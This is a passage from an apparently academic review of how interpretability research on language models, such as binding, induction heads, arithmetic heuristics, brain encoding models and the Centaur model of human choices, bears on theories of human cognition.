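$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\, \mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\, \mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

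$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and the $w$ terms are their weights. The first term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of only one group. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 with the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

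These models therefore do not look up an exact address the way a program does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that people, too, tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. That resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many kinds of memory could produce the same pattern.

### Following what characters believe

Binding also helps models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies this with short stories. In one example, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

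Prakash and colleagues found that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the numbers of the character and container that go with it. When the question arrives, the model uses the numbers for Carla and her container to identify the second drink as the answer, then uses that result to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback. In a lookback, the model stores an address next to some content, later forms a matching pointer, and uses attention to match the two and bring the content forward. This suits a system that processes a story before it receives the question.

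The best evidence comes from a second story in which Carla appears first and pours tea. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from this story into the original one. When they did this in layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "beer", although Carla has coffee in the original story and tea in the second. The copied activations must have represented "the first drink" rather than any particular drink. After layer 56, copying the activations produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by then.

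If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback to update what Bob knows. The researchers could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves, because their stories had only two characters. With so few items, each one is also first or last in its list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by position works best. The same mechanism may be less reliable in a story with a dozen characters.

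A program might instead keep a table of who knows what and update it after every sentence. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for such a table in Llama-3.1-70B as it read about changes to the contents of seven boxes. Probes of the activations at the final token found no consistent record of all the boxes. A record might exist in a form the probes could not read, but the result fits the lookback account, in which the model leaves information where it first appeared and fetches it only when a question requires it.

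### Relations between words

A model that has bound "Warsaw" to "Poland" may have learned only that pair. In *Large Language Models as Cognitive Models*, Pavlick (2024) contrasts this with a systematic model, which has a "capital of" function it can apply to any country. She describes an experiment in which she, Jack Merullo and Carsten Eickhoff took part of a model's computation from a question about the capital of Poland and inserted it while the model processed "beep boop China beep boop". The model produced "Beijing". The inserted part evidently represented the relation, because inserting the answer would have produced "Warsaw".

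Opiełka and Stevenson have looked for relations that are more abstract than this. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines abstraction as invariance. If $x$ is an example of a relation and $t$ is a change that preserves its meaning, such as a translation or a new question format, an abstract representation $f$ should stay the same:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

The heads for "opposite of" that Opiełka and Stevenson presented at the symposium come close to this standard and also influence the model's answers. They sometimes represented the right relation when the model answered incorrectly, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model failed to recognise the relation.

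The lack of a similar direction for "successor of" may help explain why models have trouble with some analogies, such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to ijl", which depends on knowing that d follows c and l follows k. But the result covers only one kind of representation in one set of heads. A model might represent an ordered series in a way that a search for directions would miss, as with the days of the week, which form a loop.

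### A rule that applies to any word

Yang and colleagues used the ABA pattern, together with ABB ("fox lamp lamp"), to test whether a model has rules that apply to any word. Llama3-70B saw two examples made of random words and had to complete a third, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The researchers found three kinds of attention heads that do most of the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within each example and represent the last one by its role, A or B.
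2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of texts with the same answer. "Lamp fox lamp, cup rain cup, tree shoe" follows ABA, and "Fox lamp lamp, rain cup cup, shoe tree" follows ABB, so the next word in both is "tree". If the first two kinds of heads represent roles, copying their activations from the second text into the first should make the model apply ABB to "tree shoe" and answer "shoe", which is wrong for both texts. The interventions shifted the model's predictions toward this answer. Disabling the heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while in a control condition the researchers had to disable almost all the heads in the model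 to get the same result.

The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. People also reason better about some subjects, so human reasoning may also involve only approximate symbols.

### Where the symbols come from

Some features of transformers might make symbols easier to learn. For example, attention compares items with one another, and it uses separate vectors to find information and to pass it on. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether networks need these features by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They then changed each network's activations by adding a vector that should change A to B or B to A, and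 measured how often the answer changed to fit the other rule.

The variety of the training data mattered most. With 200 training examples, the answer almost never changed, and with 100,000 it always did. The success rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 words and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, it was 5% for networks that learned two rules but 95% for networks that learned ten. Networks with small vocabularies first learned a solution based on word statistics, and learned the symbolic one only after much longer training.

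The network's design mattered far less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer one at a time, and the intervention still worked at least 90% of the time on average. It worked every time on a network made only of multi-layer perceptrons, which has no attention, though this network took about twice as long to learn the task. Multi-layer perceptrons also learned binding IDs.

In one experiment, each word appeared in only one role during training, and the test reversed the roles. This is similar to asking whether someone who has seen "John" only as the lover can understand a sentence in which John is the beloved. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with larger vocabularies passed. The intervention became less effective as more words were limited to one role in training, even though networks with large vocabularies still passed the test. Some networks may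 therefore apply the rule in a way that the intervention does not detect.

The task may require little symbolic machinery. A network that learns only ABA and ABB could just switch between copying the fourth word and copying the fifth. This switch applies to any word, as a rule should, but it is much simpler than a language of thought in which rules combine to form unlimited new thoughts. The small networks also developed only the first of the three kinds of heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B.

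### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", although arithmetic seems ideal for symbols because the rules for adding and carrying work for any numbers. Many neurons each respond to a narrow pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder. For 47 + 35, one neuron might promote all answers from 80 to 89 and another all answers that end in 2. Together they single out 82, although neither neuron adds the numbers.

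*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tests whether models use the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, in a story or in Python code. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of a set of multiplication problems in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in stories. If the model extracted the two numbers and applied one rule for multiplication, its accuracy would not vary this much unless it often misread the problem.

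The researchers found a compact group of neurons in the later layers that was important in all three formats. For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state.

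The copied activations may have produced this result simply by carrying the answer from one run to the other. Both runs had the same numbers and therefore the same answer. The researchers copied neuron activations from layer 16 onwards at the position where the model gives its answer, and a linear probe can usually read the answer there from layer 19. The shared neurons also behave less alike across formats than the conclusion suggests. On average, only 31% of them fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three formats, although most of the others overlapped partly.

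Llama models thus seem to use something like variables for ABA patterns and a collection of heuristics for sums. Li and Webb's results suggest one possible reason, since their networks developed symbols when the training data made shortcuts useless. Nothing about the individual words helps a model complete an ABA pattern. But numbers below 1,000 are common in text and have fixed sizes and last digits, so narrow rules about them are often right.

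### What remains of the classical argument

Li and Webb provide the best case that this work refutes the argument. If a plain perceptron can learn abstract roles from varied examples, symbols don't have to be built into a network or an infant's brain. This is strong evidence against the claim that such machinery must be innate, but it shows only that such learning is possible with a lot of data. An infant in a laboratory learns a pattern from far fewer than 100,000 examples, although the infant has also been hearing speech for months.

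The best argument for the opposite reading is Fodor and Pylyshyn's own prediction that a network able to think systematically would turn out to implement a symbol system. The networks learned to use roles, labels, addresses and pointers, and the most successful explanations of them use terms from computer programming. Yang and colleagues accept that their results can be read as a vindication in this sense, even though the results contradict the claim about innateness.

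But the symbolic description is not enough to predict these networks' answers. If they merely implemented symbols, it would be, apart from occasional breakdowns. Researchers need a bell curve to predict which item a model will retrieve from the middle of a list, similar labels cause errors, and success at multiplication depends on the notation. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that people also make mistakes because of limited memory and attention, yet their knowledge is still symbolic. This reply is reasonable for binding, where the errors look like noise in an otherwise orderly system, but less convincing for arithmetic, where researchers have found no general rule underlying the errors.

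Pavlick takes a third position, that language models could reveal kinds of structure that neither side had in mind. She points to experiments in which people prefer to practise one type of example at a time when a task follows a rule, and a mixture when it doesn't. Psychologists have usually attributed these two effects to separate learning mechanisms, but a single network can show both.

This position fits the evidence best, because the same models contain good approximations of variables, blurred ones and collections of heuristics. It also replaces a yes-or-no question with ones that experiments can answer, such as how much variety a learner needs before it develops variables. But it could accommodate almost any result, so it needs predictions that could fail. One could come from asking about the same fact in opposite directions. In a symbol system, a single record that Ann loves pie would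 answer both "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves pie?", but models rely on different mechanisms for the two questions. Researchers could test whether the two questions lead to different errors in long lists, first in models and then in people.

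## Comparing a model's mechanism with human behaviour and brain recordings

Language models and people both recall the ends of a list better than the middle. To find out whether they share a mechanism, researchers have to derive a prediction about people from the model and test it. Deriving the prediction requires a linking assumption, which connects a number inside the model to something measurable in a person.

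| Quantity in the model | Assumed counterpart in people | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the neighbours of a repeated word | How strongly one memory brings back another | Order of recall |
| How widely attention spreads over earlier words | Competition between remembered words | Reading times and errors |
| Surprisal of a word | How unexpected a reader finds it | How long the eyes rest on it |
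| Activations for each word of a story | Information the brain represents | Brain responses |

If the prediction fails, either people lack the mechanism or the linking assumption is wrong.

### Induction heads and the order in which people recall words

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling "table", they tend to recall a word that was near it in the list (temporal contiguity), and more often a later word than an earlier one (forward asymmetry). Similarly, when a word reappears in a text, induction heads attend to the word that followed it last time. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares these heads with the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential model of free recall.

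According to CMR, memory keeps a running context, a blend of recent experience that changes a little with every word:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, and $t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is what that word contributes to it. The number $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps its length at 1. CMR stores each word with the context that preceded it. Recalling a word brings back both the word's own contribution and the old context stored with it, which together cue the next recall.

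Suppose the list is "light, cat, table, water, stone", with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.8$, and someone has just recalled "table". Suppose also that the cue is 80% old context and 20% the word itself, ignoring anything left over from earlier recalls. The cue then matches the contexts stored with the other words as follows.

| Word | Place relative to "table" | Match through the old context | Match through the word itself | Total |
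|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| light | 2 before | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| cat | 1 before | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| water | 1 after | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| stone | 2 after | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

Contiguity arises because the context changes slowly, so words that were close together have similar contexts. The asymmetry arises because "table" became part of the context only after it appeared, so "table" helps to retrieve the later words "water" and "stone" but not the earlier word "cat".

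Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR's two steps correspond to those of one kind of induction circuit. In this circuit, one head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and passes on its position, and a second head uses that position to find the word that came next. In CMR, the recalled word retrieves its old context, and the context retrieves a neighbouring word. The better-known induction circuit, which starts by copying information about each token to the next position, matches CMR less closely.

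Ji-An and colleagues also compared the heads' behaviour with CMR's. They gave 12 models a random sequence of words twice and recorded how each head's attention scores depended on the distance from a word's first occurrence. Then they fitted CMR to each head's scores. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ were in the range that fits human recall. In most models, ablating the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best impaired the use of earlier text to predict later text more than ablating random heads did. The researchers caution that some other property of these heads could be responsible.

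A good fit to CMR is not enough to show that a head is human-like. The bell curve is a weak alternative to CMR, because it has to fall off equally on both sides of its peak. CMR can also fit some heads that attend mainly to the repeated word itself, whereas people seldom recall the same word twice in a row.

The clearest mismatch is in scale. Ji-An and colleagues fitted the raw attention scores, which vary more than human recall data do. A transformer then exponentiates the scores to get attention weights, which exaggerates the differences. For example, scores of 10, 7 and 6 become weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A head's scores can therefore fall off gradually, as human recall does, while nearly all its attention goes to one word.

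Models' predictions show the same sharpness. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle, a design from *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), and averaged the results over 5,000 orderings of the words. People are most likely to continue with the next word on the list, then the one before, then the one two places later, and so on outwards. Five of the models instead strongly favoured only the next word. One favoured repeating the same word, and two Llama models showed almost no preference.

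Induction heads contribute to this peak. In one Mistral model, the probability of the next word was 4.3% after Bajaj and colleagues ablated a single induction head and 1.4% after they ablated 100. Ablating 100 other heads raised it to 6.9%. In a separate task, models had to reproduce lists of 14 letters in order. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced a Llama model's probability of continuing with the correct letter from 98% to 28%, while ablating 50 other heads left it at 90%. However, ablating 100 other heads also reduced it to 21%, so the comparison is informative only when few enough heads are ablated that the model still works.

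People and models both retrieve items through their neighbours, but people do so much less precisely. Ji-An and colleagues suggest why this imprecision is useful to people. If someone stored the next word poorly, a blurred context still lets them continue with another word nearby. A transformer keeps an exact record of every earlier token, so imprecision is less useful to it. If this explanation is right, training a model with random noise in its stored activations should make its preferences fall off more gradually.

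### Remembering the order of events in a novel

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested memory over a much longer span. The researchers recruited 97 members of the online reading community Goodreads who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the previous 30 days. The readers saw two 50-word passages at a time and said which came first in the novel. Two Llama models did the same task with the whole novel in their input.

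Both people and models were more accurate when the passages were further apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but the larger model was more accurate than people when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

Psychologists disagree about how people judge the order of events. One theory is that memory contains a signal for when something happened. Another is that people work out the order from the plot. For example, a detective can explain a murder only after it occurs. To test which theory applies to the models, Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so they did not need the plot to judge the order.

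In each model, the researchers then found one attention head that carries a time signal along a single direction. They identified the direction using a list of random nouns, so it doesn't depend on any story. When the model rereads a passage in the question, the head retrieves the signal stored when the passage first appeared. Removing the signal at that point reduced accuracy by 10 to 15%. Making it 1.75 times as strong improved the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%.

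This is good evidence of how the models judge order, but the resemblance to human accuracy is weak evidence that people do it the same way. Readers who relied entirely on the plot would probably also find distant passages easier to order, because more of the story lies between them. Pink and colleagues considered it infeasible to have people read a whole shuffled novel, but a shuffled short story would be a practical substitute. Readers who have a time signal should still be able to order its passages, while readers who depend on the plot should do little better than chance.

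### Attention and working memory in reading

Readers also have to retrieve words they saw only a moment ago. In 2021, Ryu and Lewis developed the parallel between attention and cue-based retrieval. They compared a head's attention scores to how strongly a reader's memory search activates each word, and used attention entropy to measure the competition between words. If a head gives each earlier word $j$ the weight $a_j$, its entropy is

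$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

Suppose an attention head helps find the subject of "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". If it gives "keys" a weight of 0.9 and "cabinet" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The linking assumption is that higher entropy means more interference, so readers should slow down or make mistakes where the entropy is higher.

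*A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) points out a gap in the parallel. Ryu and Lewis studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and so would perform 144 retrievals at every word. They concentrated on a few heads whose attention followed grammatical relations. That is reasonable, but having more heads to choose from makes it easier to find one that looks human. The 2023 study avoided the choice by building a network with a single head, which performs one retrieval per word and still captured interference effects like those in human reading.

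It is also unclear what readers search when they retrieve something from memory. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) compared attention over sequences of words with attention over grammatical structures. The results suggest that readers use memories of both.

Comparing whole network designs has been less informative. *Human Sentence Processing* (2020) found that transformers explained reading times and electrical brain activity better than a recurrent network, and took this as evidence for cue-based retrieval. But *Revenge of the Fallen* (2024) reported that recurrent models match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension. The transformers' advantage in the 2020 study may therefore have come from the particular networks compared rather than from a resemblance between attention and human memory.

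### When the wrong apple makes a story seem coherent

Interference can also make readers overlook a contradiction. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this using short stories in Dutch that end with a sentence like "Next morning, Megan again ate an apple". The word "again" makes sense only if she had eaten an apple before.

| What Megan ate | What she did not eat | Does "again" fit? | Models' surprisal at "apple" |
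|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | yes | lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | yes | second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | no | second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | no | highest |

The third and fourth stories are equally incoherent, but earlier eye-tracking experiments had found that people read stories like the third more easily. The apple that Megan did not eat seems to interfere with readers' memory of what she did eat. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion. All ten models in the study likewise had lower surprisal in the third story than in the fourth. Takmaz and colleagues also compared surprisal from two of the models with the eye-tracking data and found that it predicted how long readers looked at the critical part of the sentence.

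A simpler explanation is that models assign a higher probability to any word that has already appeared, a tendency other researchers have called contextual entrainment. "Apple" appears earlier in the third story but not in the fourth. Takmaz and colleagues see this tendency as related to the human illusion. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because the second and third stories each mention an apple once before the final sentence, and surprisal was lower in the second, where Megan ate it.

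The ablation experiment has the same ambiguity. In one Dutch GPT-2 model, Takmaz and colleagues disabled the 25 heads whose attention entropy differed most between the third and fourth stories. This changed surprisal in the first three stories but not in the fourth. They conclude that these heads probably track what "again" refers to. But only the first three stories mention an apple, so heads that merely promote repeated words would produce the same result. A story that mentions an apple in passing, for example in a painting on the wall, could separate the explanations. If that mention reduced surprisal as much as the uneaten apple does, the models would be responding to repetition. Testing people on the same stories would show whether they respond to repetition too.

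### Predicting brain activity from a model's activations

Reading times give one number per word, while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan gives a signal for each of thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels. An encoding model tries to predict these signals. People listen to a story in the scanner, a language model processes the same text, and researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's activations for each voxel $v$:

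$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_j w_{vj}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is activation $j$ at time $t$, and $w_{vj}$ is its weight for that voxel. There are often thousands of activations and only an hour or two of scanning, so ordinary regression would mostly fit noise. Researchers tend to use ridge regression instead, which penalises large weights. They then predict the signal for a part of the story they left out of the fit, and correlate the prediction with the measured signal.

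Even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1, because scans are noisy. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation that the noise allows. Researchers can estimate it by playing the same story twice and checking how well the two recordings agree. In an invented example, an encoding model reaches 0.30 in a voxel where the ceiling is 0.50:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.60$$

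A score of 0.60 means that the model explains 36% of the variance it could explain, not 60%, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation (0.09 out of a possible 0.25). The score also depends on the estimated ceiling. If the researchers had put the ceiling at 0.40, the same predictions would have scored 0.75.

A high score can have several causes besides a shared mechanism. The regression can use anything in the activations that varies with the brain signal, such as sentence length. It is also insensitive to how the network arranges its information. If we mixed the activations linearly and reversibly, a regression without a penalty would make exactly the same predictions. Two networks that find the capital of France by different algorithms would also both represent "Paris", so both would fit a brain signal related to Paris.

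*From Prediction to Understanding* gives the example of networks trained on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, so they had apparently not learned the laws.

The same review suggests using interpretability to test one particular property of a model's representations, which an overall score does not do. In some language models, adding a particular vector to the activations for "good" produces "bad", and the same vector turns other words into their opposites. If brains organise concepts similarly, the difference between a person's brain responses to "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference between their responses to "hot" and "cold".

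Sparse autoencoder features could also make encoding models easier to interpret. A researcher could see whether a voxel's weights favour features for places or for the past tense, for example. They would still need to interpret the weights carefully, because ridge regression spreads weight over features that tend to occur together. Removing a feature and measuring how much prediction accuracy falls would be a better test.

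### Ablating a multilingual model and measuring the fit again

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a model's weights in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They used brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who had listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language. Encoding models based on six multilingual language models predicted the scans best in the brain's language network.

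To find the important weights, Cui and colleagues trained each language model further on each of three languages and multiplied every weight by its gradient. This product estimates how much the model's errors would change if the weight were zero. They called the weights that mattered for all three languages the shared core, and found others that mattered mainly for one language. They then set the top 1% of each group to zero and compared the ablated models with the intact ones.

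Ablating the shared core reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60% on average. Ablating the weights for one language had smaller effects, which were strongest for native speakers of that language. Ablating the English or French weights also had a larger effect for speakers of the other language than for Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues conclude that comprehension relies mostly on processes common to all three languages, with some specialisation for each.

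The 60% drop is hard to interpret because the ablation left the models barely able to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, roughly as a number of equally likely options. In one Qwen model it rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model's vocabulary has only around 150,000 tokens, so it would have done better by guessing at random. Activations that no longer carry much information about the text cannot predict a listener's response to it. Cui and colleagues also ablated random weights as a control, but most weights matter little, so this probably damaged the models much less. They acknowledge the problem and propose comparing ablations that damage the models' language ability equally.

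The ablations for single languages are more informative, since the models kept working. Even so, a model that has become worse at French will provide poorer predictors for French listeners, however their brains process the language. The core is shared between languages within the model, but the experiment could not show whether any one brain uses the same process for two languages, because each participant heard only one. Scanning bilinguals could show this, and Cui and colleagues suggest it as a next step. They claim only that certain properties of the models' representations are necessary for predicting the brain's responses, not that the brain runs the same algorithm as a transformer.

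### Do networks and brains converge?

The six models in that study came from three companies and differed in design and training text, yet they predicted the scans about equally well, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. One possible reason is that different networks end up with similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. Futrell and Mahowald think that the representations that different designs converge on are good hypotheses about the brain.

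Researchers can test for convergence by comparing neighbours. They give a vision network 1,000 pictures and a language model the 1,000 captions. For each picture, they list the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly, do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many items appear on both lists. By chance, two lists of ten would share about 1% of their items. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the representations at once.

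In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that network size distorts measures of representational similarity. Wider and deeper networks can score higher even if their representations are no more alike. For instance, if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this using the scores they got after shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The networks' representations still matched to a significant degree in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

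The weaker claim still matters for cognitive science, because psychologists particularly want to explain judgements of similarity. But two systems can both represent a wolf as more like a dog than like a table and still compute this in different ways. The match may also come from the training data. People wrote the captions and chose what to photograph, so networks trained on either could learn human ideas of similarity. A stricter test would train networks on material that people did little to select, such as footage from automatic wildlife cameras, and compare each item's neighbours in those networks with its neighbours in human brain recordings.

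## Interpreting networks trained on human choices

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from text or pictures, and researchers checked afterwards whether they resembled people. Researchers can also train a network to predict what people do in psychological experiments, then examine it for a theory of how people do it. Because such a network is trained to match human behaviour, a good match is no longer evidence that it works as people do.

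The largest such network is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025).

### How Centaur learned to predict choices

Binz and colleagues kept Llama's 70 billion weights fixed and added a small correction to the matrices in every layer. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by the matrix $W$, the corrected output is

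$$Y = XW + \alpha\, X L_1 L_2$$

The matrix $L_1$ condenses the input to eight numbers, $L_2$ expands them, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Because the input is condensed so much, the corrections increase the number of weights in the model by only 0.15%. Training the corrections took five days on one graphics processor.

The training data, Psych-101, came from 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The researchers transcribed the experiments by hand. Each transcript contains the instructions and one participant's whole session, trial by trial, for example which key the participant pressed and how many points it earned. Centaur can therefore use everything a participant has done so far to predict the next choice. Training raised the probability of the participants' responses, but not of the rest of the text.

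### Predictions for new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants and scored each model's predictions by the average surprisal of those participants' choices, using natural logarithms. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and a collection of 14 existing cognitive and statistical models 0.56. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, and the existing models gave it 57%. Centaur beat the existing models in all but one experiment.

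The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants. A cautious gambler and a reckless one therefore got the same parameters, whereas Centaur can pick up such differences from the earlier choices in the transcript.

Centaur was also tested on predicting choices in experiments that were not in its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task, with magic carpets in place of the usual spaceships. In the usual version, participants pick one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other, and the participant may find treasure on the planet. If a ship makes a rare flight to the other planet and the participant finds treasure there, someone who simply repeats rewarded actions (a model-free strategy) will pick the same ship again, while someone who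 uses knowledge of the routes (a model-based strategy) will switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive models used parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101, but those parameters were poorly suited to the gambling task. Having three options was also less new to Centaur than it may seem, because Psych-101 includes gambling tasks with two options and with more than three.

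In a harder test, Centaur generated whole sessions by responding to its own earlier choices. Its simulated participants in the two-step task ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as people do.

Binz and colleagues examined Centaur's internal states only with encoding models of brain data. Centaur's activations predicted brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. For people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher, and the difference was not significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues leave sparse autoencoders and similar methods to future work, so the study does not explain how Centaur arrives at its predictions.

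### Behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no cognitive mechanisms. Such mechanisms rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, for example, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict such data. Orr and colleagues also argue that a failed prediction would not correct any particular idea about the mind, because the fault could lie in the training data, the training method or any of 70 billion weights.

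Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human players in economic games with 64% accuracy and artificial players with only 35%. This doesn't answer the objection, because Centaur was trained on human data and the result doesn't show what it could have learned from other data.

But the objection applies to Centaur as it stands, not to what researchers might find inside it. Nobody has described Centaur's mechanism. If interventions showed that it stores a value for each option and updates that value after each reward, researchers could propose that people do the same, a specific claim that experiments could refute. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a first step and say the next is to translate it into a theory. *From Prediction to Understanding* likewise treats interpretability as a source of hypotheses about people.

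In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise the inference that a model whose outputs match people's must also share their mechanisms. They call this the ascription fallacy and compare it to explaining an aeroplane's flight by the way birds fly. To show that other systems can match Centaur's outputs, they gave five language models information about the rewards in the two-step task, without training them on Psych-101. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51.

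This experiment is weaker than the argument it supports. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, while Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The models also depended heavily on information about the reward in the current trial, which a participant doesn't have when choosing. Without it, the two models that Da Pelo and colleagues retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. The logical point still holds, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices even if these five models don't.

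Da Pelo and colleagues also rated Centaur against four requirements drawn from theories of human learning. They concluded that it meets only one, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. It clearly fails to have a limited working memory like a person's. Their other two verdicts, that it doesn't learn from feedback during the task and doesn't plan using the routes, are less secure because they rest on Centaur's design and not on an examination of its activations. Centaur's weights do stay fixed during a session. In the standard theory of learning from rewards, however, the quantity that changes is the value $Q$ of an option:

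$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The updating rule stays the same. A network with fixed weights could keep such values in its activations, and researchers could use probes and interventions to test whether Centaur does.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found more direct evidence that Centaur differs from people. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. It could also be made to give a reaction time of 1 millisecond. That figure is only text the model generated, not a measure of its processing speed, but no person could respond that fast. Both results suggest that training on human choices does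 not reliably give a model human limits in tests unlike its training data.

### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Participants have to understand a task to choose sensibly, but a network might predict their choices from other cues. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. Centaur might have inferred the task from the remaining text, so Liu and Ding (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025) made larger changes to the four tasks where it predicts choices best.

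One condition removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial. Another replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. The third left only the participant's sequence of choices, with no description of the options or rewards. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions and on two of the four in the third. It always did best with the original text.

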